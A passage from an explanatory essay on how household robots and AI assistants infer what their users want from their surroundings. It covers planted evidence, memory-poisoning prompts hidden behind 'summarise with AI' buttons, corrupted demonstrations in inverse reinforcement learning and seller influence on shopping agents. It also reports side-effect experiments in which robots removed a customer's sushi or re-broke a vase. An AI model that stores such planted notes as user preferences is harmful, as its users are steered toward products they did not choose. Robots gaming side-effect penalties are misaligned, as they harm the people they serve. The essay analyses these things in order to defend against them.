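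Alice's choice after a complete breakdown is even better evidence of what she likes, because the breakdown lowers the cost of change. While the landlord's kitchen blind works, replacing it would cost her £40 and take an hour with a drill, so she might leave it up for years without liking it. Once it breaks beyond repair, she has to buy another blind anyway, and choosing a different kind may cost almost nothing extra. Like the employees in the year when Handel's firm made everyone choose again, she has no default. If she buys the same blind, she probably likes it, unless it was the only one that fitted the brackets.

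Workarounds, by contrast, suggest disapproval. Alice has hung a large cloth over one beige wall, put a lamp in the corner to avoid using the ceiling light, and wedged a folded beer mat under a door that rattles. Each of these suggests that something bothers her at least as much as the trouble of the workaround. If she has not changed the thing itself, it probably bothers her by less than k. The robot therefore gets both a lower and an upper limit on g, which is more than it can learn from an untouched wall. It has to be careful with things that people enjoy for their own sake. Alice may just like the cloth, so it is weaker evidence of disapproval than the beer mat.

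Workarounds can also hide the problem they were meant to solve. Once the cloth is up, repainting the wall behind it would gain Alice very little, so she might turn down an offer of free paint. Her refusal would be only weak evidence that she likes beige, and the robot should look instead at her earlier choice to cover the wall.

Copying a feature somewhere else is among the strongest signs of approval, because the reasons for leaving the original alone don't apply in the new place. Suppose 40% of people who like beige would choose it for a workroom like Alice's, compared with 2% of people who don't like it. If she paints the workroom beige herself, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 1, and the robot's estimate rises from 0.526 to about 0.96. This assumes she made a fresh choice. If the landlord had left two spare tins of beige in the cupboard, she might have used them to save money.

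The most direct sign of approval is what she does when change would take little money or effort. Suppose the landlord offers to repaint her flat in any colour for free, moving the furniture himself and doing the work while she is on holiday. If only 10% of tenants who dislike beige would refuse, her refusal raises the estimate to 0.909. The robot should not multiply this by the evidence from the years before. Anyone who would turn down free paint would certainly not have paid for it, so those years add no evidence beyond the refusal.

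The robot's presence also makes many changes easier. Before it came, moving the sofa took two people and an afternoon. Now Alice only has to ask. If the sofa is still in the same place a year later, that is much better evidence that she is happy with it than its staying there in all the years before, provided that it has occurred to her to ask. It may well not have in the first few weeks, because people who stopped noticing a draught or a badly placed lamp long ago don't think to mention it as soon as help arrives. Alice's first request may come only after a visitor bumps into the lamp.

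## Can third parties arrange the world to mislead an AI about its principal?

Once robots and other assistants spend people's money according to what they observe, third parties have a reason to arrange what they observe. A coffee company might want its packets on Alice's shelf mainly because her robot will see them there. Evidence is planted when a third party changes what an AI will see so that the AI forms a false belief about what its principal wants. The landlord and Ben didn't plant evidence, because the landlord painted Alice's walls before anyone thought of giving her a robot, and Ben bought his bookcase to hold books.

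Planting a packet is different from giving the AI an order. If someone leaves a leaflet on the doormat with an order for robots to buy more coffee, Alice's robot can ignore it. Developers already instruct assistants to treat such text as information, not as a command. Those instructions don't help with a planted packet, because it contains no command to refuse and the robot is supposed to learn from packets.

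Changing Alice's own tastes is also different from misleading the robot. If she tries a free sample and comes to love the coffee, the robot will be right to believe that she likes it, even though someone might object to how the company won her over.

Most things that other people do to Alice's surroundings are not aimed at an AI. Companies gave away samples long before kitchens had robots, and a sample can mislead a robot just as easily when nobody meant it to. Intention matters because a company can find out what persuades robots and do more of it, whereas dust settles at the same rate whatever robots believe about it.

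Planted evidence like the packet also works only if the robot doesn't understand who put it there and why. An honest message depends on that understanding, as when Ben leaves a chair across his doorway and people stay out because they know he put it there to stop them.

Individuals as well as companies can plant misleading evidence. If Ben wants a warmer flat, he could turn up the thermostat the night before the robot's first morning and hope the robot thinks Alice chose the setting.

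### Free samples

Suppose one person in five prefers brand X coffee, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that Alice does. If she prefers it, there is a packet in her kitchen with probability 0.9. If she doesn't, the probability is 0.1, because guests bring coffee and shops run out of other brands. The robot sees a packet, and its estimate becomes

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

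Now suppose the maker leaves free packets in half of all homes, whatever the people there like. Someone who prefers X has none in the kitchen only if she hasn't bought any and didn't get a sample, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For everyone else, the probability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The chances of finding a packet are therefore 0.95 and 0.55, and the right estimate is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55) = 0.19 / 0.63 ≈ 0.30

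This is explaining away, with the maker in Ben's role. A robot that doesn't consider the maker stays at 0.69, and the maker gains the difference between the two figures.

Suppose 1,000 homes have such robots, and each robot orders X if it estimates at least a 50% chance that its principal prefers X. Without samples, 260 robots order X, and 180 of their principals prefer it. With samples, 630 robots order X, but only 190 of their principals prefer it. The samples gain the maker 370 orders, 360 of them for people who would rather have something else.

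An *empty* shelf lowers the estimate to about 0.03 with or without samples, because the maker can add packets but can't take them away. So the robots that ignore the samples are too confident in the homes with packets and about right in the others. Their average estimate over all 1,000 homes is 0.45, though only 20% of people prefer X. Robots that allow for the samples average exactly 0.2.

### Right on average and still steered

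A robot that is right on average can still be manipulated by a third party. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one person can often profit from influencing what another learns, even when the second person reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the first is doing.

Their main example is a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

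If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty people and for 30 of the 70 innocent people. When the judge sees this result, the probability of guilt is exactly one half, and she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie, but the prosecutor could break the tie by making the investigation slightly more accurate.) When she sees the other result, she knows the defendant is innocent.

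The judge convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her beliefs are still right on average, because she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the true rate of 0.3. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, having to match this average is the only limit that perfect reasoning places on what the prosecutor can make her believe. The investigation doesn't improve her accuracy, since she decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly and would do the same by acquitting everyone.

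The prosecutor gains because the judge's choice doesn't change smoothly with her beliefs. She acquits by default, so he loses nothing when a result convinces her that a defendant is innocent. He can therefore let some results make her certain of innocence so that the others leave her with just enough doubt about it to convict.

The coffee maker can do the same to a robot that knows about the samples. If it leaves samples in half of all homes, an informed robot that sees a packet puts the probability that its principal prefers X at only 0.30, so it does not order more. But if the maker leaves them in only one home in seven, X is in 366 kitchens out of 1,000, and the principal prefers it in 183 of these. A robot that sees a packet then puts the probability at exactly one half and orders more. The maker gets 366 orders instead of 260, even though the robots know how many samples it gave out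 and reason correctly. The robots choose correctly for 800 people, the same number as if they had never looked in the cupboard.

A robot that credits every packet to its principal ends up with false beliefs, and every extra sample makes them worse. Knowing the maker's strategy keeps the robot's beliefs accurate, but they are still less informative than they would have been without samples. The maker also gains much less from a robot that knows its strategy, and gains nothing unless it limits the samples.

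Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't lie about a result or hide it, and the judge sees how he set up the investigation. A company that plants packets is under none of these constraints. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* looks at a case in between. In its example, a central bank publishes a report on the economy. With some probability, the report is the official one that the government committed to in advance. Otherwise, the government chooses its contents. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which kind of report it has read. Similarly, the robot can't tell by looking whether an unlabeled packet is an honest trace of Alice's shopping or the maker's work.

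### When planting stops paying

Putting samples in one home in seven works only if the robots know how many samples there are. If they have to guess, and they believe that one home in seven has a sample, the maker can do better by putting one in every home and getting 1,000 orders. Robots that expect this will conclude that a packet is equally likely to be there whatever their principals drink. The likelihood ratio is then 1, their estimate stays at 0.2, and none of them orders X.

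A signal that is easy to fake therefore stops persuading observers once they expect people to fake it. The maker ends up worse off than if samples had never existed, because the 260 robots that used to order X on genuine evidence have stopped. This gives an honest maker a reason to label its samples, or to let someone independent count them. A dishonest rival could also teach robots to ignore X by leaving unlabelled packets of it in people's kitchens.

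A signal can remain reliable if faking it costs more than it earns. Suppose a packet costs the maker £1 and a robot's regular order brings in £20 of profit. Planting packets is profitable if more than one home in twenty starts ordering. A coffee machine that takes only X's capsules might cost the maker £100 to give away. No maker would spend £100 to earn £20, so a robot that finds such a machine can be fairly sure that somebody in the flat wanted it enough to pay for it, though that could have been Ben. The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can show employers who is able, even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one.

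However, whether a feature is too expensive to fake depends on how much the faker would gain. If each machine brings in £400 of profit from capsules, the maker will happily give it away. Companies have sold printers cheaply for years because they make their money on the ink. The robot therefore has to compare the cost of faking a feature with the faker's likely gain, which is more work than looking up the price. Digital traces, such as messages, ratings and stored notes, usually cost almost nothing to fake, so a robot should expect them to become unreliable as evidence first.

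### Corrupted demonstrations

The experiments closest to planted evidence come from inverse reinforcement learning. They use records of behaviour instead of the state of a room, but the learner makes the same error of crediting one person with what another did.

Alipanah's (2025) master's thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, studied a widely used method that looks for a reward function under which a noisily rational person would, on average, produce the same features as the demonstrations. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations, some of them supplied by an attacker, and assumed that they all came from one expert. The attacker tried to make the learner perform as badly as possible by the expert's real standards, but had to keep the average features of the fake demonstrations within a set distance of the expert's so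 that they would not stand out.

If a learner matches the averages exactly, its performance is easy to work out:

V_learned = (1 − δ) × V_expert + δ × V_fake

Here V is the average score under the expert's true reward function and δ is the share of fake demonstrations. The attacker can't control the first term, so the most damaging fakes are the lowest-scoring ones within the permitted distance.

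*Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) describes one simulated world where the learner had to walk along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping off the cliff cost 10. When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the learner's score fell by about 10 points, roughly as much as when 50% were random, even though both kinds had the same limit on how much they could differ from genuine demonstrations. When that limit was tight, the fakes did much less damage, even if there were many of them.

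Malicious demonstrations did less harm in a second world, which had four connected rooms, milder penalties and more time to recover from a wrong step. Alipanah also tried using a neural network to separate the malicious demonstrations from the genuine ones. They were harder to tell apart near the cliff, where the attack did more harm, than in the four rooms.

These experiments show a false belief about what someone wants only indirectly, because Alipanah measured the learner's behaviour after it had been trained on the inferred reward function, not the function itself. The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage, since it knew the expert's true reward function and exactly how the world worked. A coffee company knows much less about Alice, but its job is easier because it only wants her robot to prefer one product, not to make it do as badly as possible. A packet of X is also the kind of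 thing someone in Alice's position might own, so the limit on suspicious fakes hardly restricts the company.

Mathematical results suggest that small falsifications could sometimes be enough to mislead an AI about its principal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that two reward functions can rank ways of behaving in opposite orders and still lead to almost identical behaviour, with the difference as small as one likes. A tiny change in what the AI sees could then reverse its conclusion. This happens when the part of the reward that distinguishes good behaviour from bad is very small compared with a part that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The proof doesn't show that people's preferences commonly look like this.

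Somebody who really lives in the flat can also mislead a robot by exaggerating. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) models two people who each give a robot one demonstration, from which it infers a single reward function. Each wants a good result during the demonstration but also wants the robot to learn something that suits them later. The paper computes one person's best demonstration given what the other wants. The robot in that model serves both people, but Ben could exaggerate in the same way to a robot that serves only Alice. Suppose the robot averages the temperatures it has seen and takes the result as Alice's preference. She has set 18°C, and Ben wants 22°C. If he sets the thermostat to 22°C for a day, the average is only 20°C, but if he puts up with 26°C for a day, the average is 22°C and the robot then keeps the flat at the temperature he wants.

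### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

Companies have already begun to plant entries in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported finding, over 60 days, 50 different prompts designed to leave lasting entries of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. The companies typically hid the prompts behind a button on a web page that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button sent the user's own assistant a request to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

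All 31 were real businesses, not criminals. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that companies can add to their websites, which the toolmakers advertise as a way to get mentioned more often by AI. (The count of companies has already become garbled. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives it as over 50, apparently by confusing prompts with companies.)

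The hidden text orders the assistant to remember something. In later conversations, the assistant no longer sees an order it could refuse, only a note that looks like all its other notes about Alice. Microsoft warns that the assistant will treat such entries as "legitimate user preferences". If Alice asks which accounting software to buy, the assistant may find a note recommending one company and suppose that she asked it to keep that in mind.

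The report shows that companies are trying this, but not how often it works. The researchers counted prompts in emailed links, not altered memories or changed recommendations. They used a fictional website to show that an assistant could store such an entry, and said that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

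Most of the prompts they published were also about which sources deserve trust, not what the user likes. If a site is unreliable, "This site is an authority on health" is a false belief about the world. It becomes a false belief about Alice only if the assistant thinks that *she* trusts the site. Both beliefs might have the same effect on the assistant's recommendations, but it could check the first against other sources of medical information, while only Alice can say whether she trusts the site.

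### What shopping agents respond to

Sellers can also influence an AI when it is about to buy something. To measure this, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then recorded which product the AI agent chose. Their main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

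All three agents favoured the top row. Under the researchers' statistical model, Claude was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product as an otherwise identical one directly below it, GPT-4.1 about 2.8 times and Gemini about 1.4 times. Among columns, GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first, while Claude preferred the middle two. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce its effect, which also remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a page.

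The agents were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop had endorsed. Because an honest label made an advertisement less effective, sellers have a reason to look for unlabeled kinds of influence, such as the product description. The researchers had another AI rewrite a product's description using information about competitors' sales. One rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

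These results show that the agents' choices changed, but not that the agents formed false beliefs about the shopper. Their instructions were to choose something that would suit a typical person, for a shopper with no particular requirements, so there were no individual preferences to misjudge. To test for false beliefs, an experiment would have to use a shopper with known tastes, let a seller change some of what the agent saw, and then use an unrelated task to test what the agent believed about that shopper. The biases of these three models are also a poor guide to those of current ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

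But a changed choice can lead to a false belief later. If Alice's shopping agent buys brand X because it was in the top row, a packet of X arrives in her kitchen. Her household robot sees the packet, perhaps with a receipt in her name, and its estimate of the probability that she prefers X rises to 0.69. The seller didn't have to plant the packet in the flat, because Alice's own agent unknowingly did.

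### Defences and what they cost

A robot could protect itself from planted packets by always assuming the worst. The table shows what happens in 1,000 homes when that assumption is right and when it is wrong, using the same figures and ordering rule.

| Samples the maker really gave | Samples the robots assume | Orders for people who prefer X | Orders for people who don't | People who get the wrong coffee |
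|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| None | Half of all homes | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Half of all homes | None | 190 | 440 | 450 |
| Half of all homes | Half of all homes | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The last column includes people who prefer X but whose robots order something else. Unnecessary suspicion raises the number of people who get the wrong coffee from 100 to 200. If a robot doesn't know whether the maker gives out samples, and both kinds of wrong order are equally bad, suspicion is worthwhile only when the probability of samples is above about 29%.

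Suspicion does more harm if the robot applies it to everything that outsiders could have arranged, because they could have arranged almost everything in a shared flat. The robot would then ignore even the picture that Ben hung at Alice's request.

The robot can defend itself more precisely by considering who had a motive to mislead it, as well as who had the opportunity. Ben has no reason to make the robot infer that Alice likes a particular picture, but a coffee company has an obvious reason to make it infer that she likes a particular coffee. The robot should also give more weight to traces that outsiders would find hard to produce. The company can put a packet on the shelf, but it can't easily make Alice finish it and buy another at full price.

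Statistical methods can limit the damage when the robot can't tell which observations are false. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) used a method called median-of-means to copy an expert's behaviour from data that included arbitrary errors. It splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose a smart dispenser reports how much washing powder Alice uses, and its maker, which also sells powder, has altered one of nine readings. The readings, in grams, are 40, 40, 50, 40, 50, 40, 50, 40 and 500. Their plain average is about 94. If the robot splits them, in order, into three groups of three, the group averages are about 43, 43 and 197, and their median is about 43. Liu and colleagues prove that even when a constant share of the demonstrations is corrupted, their algorithm is nearly as accurate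 as standard copying is on clean data.

That works only while most of the data are honest and the robot has plenty of observations. It would not have helped with the packet of coffee, which was a single observation. Methods like this also tend to discard unusual data, and Alice will be responsible for some of the unusual things in her flat. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021), which tries to detect adversarial demonstrations in a dataset, defines these as any that don't follow the best policy for the task. By that definition, an honest person's poor demonstration counts as adversarial. If Alice usually buys plain mugs, a strict enough filter could discard the souvenir mug as false evidence, although it might be better evidence of her preferences than all the plain ones.

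Provenance, a record of who or what produced something and when, addresses the problem more directly because the robot no longer has to guess where a packet came from. If the maker labels its samples and the robot finds only a labelled packet, it can treat the shelf as empty, and its estimate of the probability that Alice prefers X falls to about 0.03. The estimate should fall less if she may have put off buying coffee because she had the sample. If the robot finds a packet that she certainly chose herself, the estimate rises to 0.69 as before, however many samples are in circulation.

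But an outsider may be able to fake the record. Microsoft's defences include separating what the user says from outside content. The summary buttons make that difficult, because text from the company behind the button appears in the box where Alice normally types, and her click sends it. An assistant that records only which box the text came from will store it as hers. To avoid this, it would need to record that a link filled in the box.

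Even a correct record helps only if the AI uses it. The shopping agents in Allouah and colleagues' tests favoured the top row even after the researchers told them not to, so labelling a note as an advertiser's may not make an assistant discount it. A developer could instead keep such notes out of what the assistant reads to work out what Alice wants.

The robot can also ask Alice, since it is much harder for a coffee company to fake her answer than to plant a packet. Microsoft similarly advises people to look through their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't remember creating. This relies on people remembering what they told an assistant months ago. Alice would probably notice a note that praised a company she had never heard of, but might not question one that said she liked a coffee she sometimes drinks.

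The robot's wording also matters. "Shall I order more X?" makes X the default, so Alice might say yes without caring much, and the planted packet would have worked, with her apparent approval. "Which coffee would you like?" doesn't give X's maker that advantage.

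## What should an AI do when it does not know who made a feature?

Alice has asked her robot to clear the kitchen windowsill. A jam jar of cloudy water with a twig in it stands among the crumbs and old receipts. Alice or Ben may be growing a plant from a cutting, or the twig may have fallen into a jar that someone meant to wash. The robot can't tell which, but it still has to remove the jar, leave it or ask.

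### Remove, leave or ask

Let p be the probability that Alice wants the jar kept, which depends on what the robot believes about who put it there. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that Alice did. If she did, she wants the jar kept with probability 0.8, and if she didn't, with probability 0.2, so p is 0.5.

The other figures are invented too. Throwing out a jar that Alice wants costs 100 units, because nobody can bring back the cutting. Throwing out one that she doesn't want gains 10. Leaving the jar is worth 0, and a question costs 1 unit of her attention. Assume for now that Alice answers correctly and that the jar isn't Ben's, since his claim to it would be a limit rather than a cost. The three options are then worth

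remove: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

leave: 0

ask: 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

If the robot can't ask, it should remove the jar only when p is below 1/11, or about 0.09. If it can ask, it should do so when p is between 0.01 and 0.9, remove the jar when p is lower, and leave it when p is higher. When p is 0.5, asking gains 4 units on average, while removing the jar without asking loses 45.

The range changes with the cost of the question and the cost of a mistake.

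| Cost of asking | Loss from a wrong removal | Remove if p is | Ask if p is | Leave if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| 5 | 100 | Below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | Below 0.09 | Never | Above 0.09 |
| 1 | 5 | Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
| 3 | 5 | Below 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |

A more burdensome question narrows the range from both ends. If a mistake is easy to undo, the lower end rises, because the robot can act first and put things back if Alice objects. The robot can sometimes make its own mistakes easier to undo by putting objects it is unsure about in a box for a month instead of in the bin. That works for a mug or a letter, but the cutting would die in the box.

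### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. For the jar, before subtracting any penalty for asking, this value is 100p when p is below 1/11 and 10(1 − p) when p is above it. It peaks at about 9 units when p is 1/11, where removing the jar and leaving it are equally good. When p is 0.5, the robot is most unsure what Alice wants, but the value is only 5 units.

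Asking a question is worth nothing to this decision if the answer can't change what the robot does, and this can easily be true of questions about attribution. If the robot asks Alice whether she put the jar there, a yes raises p to 0.8 and a no lowers it to 0.2. Both are above 1/11, so the robot leaves the jar either way. Asking instead whether she wants it is worth 5 units.

Many systems nevertheless choose questions by how unsure they are. The robot in *Whose Is This?* first practises on objects whose owners it knows, and sets a threshold so that its list of plausible owners should include the true one at least 80% of the time. It then asks about objects when the list leaves their ownership uncertain. In a simulated home, it identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of objects. But the rule ignores how serious a mistake would be, so the robot would ask about a pencil as readily as about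 a passport.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that decides whether to ask the user a question before acting. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if that estimate, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the estimate for acting immediately.

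One test used simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as a wish for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of the preferences of users whose profiles were among its examples and 56.0% of those of new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. REVOIR asked fewer questions even though the test barely penalized them, which suggests that most of the extra questions didn't help.

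In a second test, users asked ambiguous factual questions. With one language model, versions that asked questions to reduce uncertainty answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models given more time to think asked fewer questions but did not consistently answer better.

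All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead. It also had only one person's wishes to learn, so choosing whom to ask was not part of its task.

### Which question, and to whom?

The robot could ask about the jar's cause, about Alice's preference or about who has a say over it.

"Did you put this here?" is a question about cause. The answer may not help the robot decide what to do with this jar, but it may help the robot interpret the next one, since someone who roots one cutting will probably root others. Alice may not remember filling the jar, though, and may even assume that it is Ben's.

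"Do you want it?" is a question about Alice's preference. Her answer is enough to decide whether to throw the jar away if the jar is hers, but if it belongs to Ben, her "no" shows only that she would be glad to have it gone.

The robot must ask "May I move it?" only of someone who can give permission. Alice can't give permission to move Ben's jar or his bookcase. If the robot doesn't know whose jar it is, it should first ask "Whose is this?" to find out whom to ask for permission. A yes to "May I move it?" also doesn't mean that anyone wants the jar moved, since Ben may agree just to be helpful.

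People sometimes answer several of these questions at once without being asked, as in the objection Tan and colleagues describe, "Don't, that's Casey's!" A robot that says "I'm about to clear the windowsill" gives people a chance to object like this, and those who don't mind need not reply. But as at Simmons's meeting, silence counts as consent only if people know that this is the time to object.

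The wording of a question can also assume too much. *EgoAsk* instructs its language model to ask about one thing at a time and not to presuppose unconfirmed facts. For example, it should ask what someone usually drinks from a cup, not why they use it only for water. "Why did you leave this jar here?" would likewise be a bad question for Alice because it presupposes that she left the jar, and she might find it rude.

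### Being asked again

The calculation assumed that every question imposes the same burden, but the burden depends partly on timing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a system interrupted people working at a computer. Interruptions in the middle of a task made people slower, more anxious and more prone to errors than interruptions at natural breaks.

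Waiting to ask can also cause problems, because people may forget what the question is about. In the study of *EgoAsk*, 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home while wearing smart glasses. In one round they decided for themselves what to teach the robot, in another it questioned them as they worked, and in a third it questioned them after they had finished. Eleven liked questions during the task best. Participants said they had to reconstruct the context less than when the questions came afterwards, although some said the questions interrupted them and preferred to wait. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

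Answering an assistant's questions can also make people check its recommendations less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a subject the assistant had asked about. After Alice tells the robot which end of the windowsill she prefers for the jar, she may not notice that it has thrown away the twig.

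These were single sessions, but a household robot might ask questions every day for years. If the tenth question of the day gets a careless answer, asking is worth less. Suppose that 5% of the time when Alice wants the jar, she says she doesn't. Asking then beats leaving only when p is below 0.6, instead of 0.9.

She can tell the robot to ask less, but it may not remember. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants learn how people want to be helped, including when to ask and when to go ahead. Over 99 sessions, four simulated users revealed their wishes through their reactions to what the assistant did. Assistants without memory chose the setting the user wanted 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Keeping notes in a file raised this to 59.2%, but three systems that searched a store of past sessions stayed at about 50%. When told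 what the user wanted, assistants chose correctly at least 96% of the time.

When a user wanted different treatment at work and in private life, even the assistants with notes applied the preference for one to the other about a quarter of the time. Such an assistant could stop asking about Alice's desk after she said it needn't ask about the kitchen. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how soon real people would lose patience.

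### Finding out without asking

The robot can avoid asking some questions if it already has a provenance record. A useful entry for the jar would include who put it there, at whose request, when, and how the robot knows. Existing household systems record some of this information. The robot in *Whose Is This?* stores dated sentences about who used each object, and *EgoAsk* stores the source and time of everything a user teaches it.

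A log of actions can still mislead. It may show that Ben filled the jar but not that Alice asked him to. It also starts on the day the robot arrives, so it doesn't show how the walls came to be beige. Stored guesses are riskier than stored observations. *Whose Is This?* attributed a boy's cup to his mother because its guesses about related objects reinforced the mistake. A full history of a flat's objects is also a considerable privacy risk, because it records what people did with them, including Ben, who didn't buy the robot.

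Seeing who looks after something is often better evidence than seeing who touched it once. If Alice tops up the water every few days, she probably wants the jar. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot that works out who owns things by watching how people use them over time. It gives more weight to someone drinking from a mug than to someone standing near it, and it can also conclude that an object is shared or that the owner is unknown. On three hours of sitcom footage, it answered about 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. With the identities mixed up in half of the observations, its accuracy fell to 50%. It also had difficulty with borrowed objects. Upkeep can mislead in a similar way, since Ben might be watering the cutting as a favour to Alice.

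Huber and colleagues stored numerical descriptions of people instead of photographs. Because these descriptions can still identify someone, the team obtained consent from everyone involved. They recommend limits on what such robots store, for how long and who can see it. Their robot also looked for places where it could learn most. In a 4.5-hour office trial, it spent more time in rooms where people were active, so in a flat it would tend to follow Alice and Ben around.

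The robot can also learn from people's absences, without watching them so closely. If Ben goes away for two weeks and the jar stays full, somebody else is looking after it. If it dries out, probably either Ben was looking after it or nobody was. This test fails if Ben asked Alice to water it while he was away, and it is too slow for things that need attention only once a year. The robot also has to know when each person is out. A burglar could use that information, and Ben may not want Alice to have it.

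Finally, the robot could move the jar a little way along the sill and see whether anyone moves it back. Suppose Alice moves things back 70% of the time if she cares about them and never if she doesn't. If the jar stays where the robot put it, p falls from 0.5 to 0.23. A second test with the same result would lower it to 0.08, just under 1/11. But if Alice never looks at that end of the sill, or thinks Ben moved the jar, the second test gives the robot no new information. Even a small move may do permanent harm if it puts the cutting in a cold draught. The robot would also be experimenting on people in their own kitchen, and if Alice found out, she might reasonably say she would rather have been asked.

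### Leaving things alone

If nobody is there to ask, the robot should leave the jar unless p is below 1/11. A more general version of this caution doesn't require any estimate of p. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied robots that lose reward for disturbing the world:

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state after the robot acts, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′ in some respect, and β is the weight given to d.

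If the baseline s′ is the state in which the robot started, the robot loses reward for changes that other people make, and so has a reason to prevent them. In one simulated restaurant, such a robot took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If s′ is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. One robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have if the robot had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, then projecting both alternatives forward to catch delayed effects.

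Their measure of disturbance, relative reachability, is

d(s, s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) is how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. To simplify, suppose it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose also that the windowsill has two irreplaceable jars and that a state describes only which of them still exist, so there are four states. With both jars intact, the robot can reach all four. If it throws one out, it can reach only two, and d is 0.5. If it throws out both, it can reach only one, and d is 0.75. A simpler measure based only on whether the robot can return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so a robot that had destroyed one jar would have no reason to spare the other.

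Nothing in this formula refers to a person. The average covers every state, whether or not anyone wants that state, so the robot doesn't need to know whose jar it is or whether anyone cares about it. It only has to separate the changes it makes from those that would have happened anyway. That is why such a penalty protected the far-away vase in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

For the same reason, the penalty protects things that nobody values. Suppose throwing out one jar earns the robot 10 units and β is 30. The penalty is then 15, so the robot keeps the jar whether it holds Alice's cutting or old dishwater. If β is 10, the penalty is 5, and the robot throws the jar out in both cases. No value of β makes the robot keep the cutting and throw out the dishwater.

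The formula also protects the results of accidents. If the robot throws away the pieces of a smashed plate, it can't get them back, so the formula counts them as a loss, just as it would a half-finished jigsaw. A penalty on any change at all would also protect dust and coffee stains. Neither penalty gives the robot a reason to water the cutting, which would dry out if the robot did nothing.

Shah and colleagues object that these methods also penalise side effects that people want. They say doing nothing is appealing because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by not acting. In a shared flat, however, those people include the landlord, Ben and several former tenants. If Ben pastes a collage over the kitchen cupboards without asking Alice, the robot can't remove it without destroying it, and the penalty for doing so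 is the same whether she loves the collage or hates it. A permanent rule of leaving things alone therefore favours whoever acted first.

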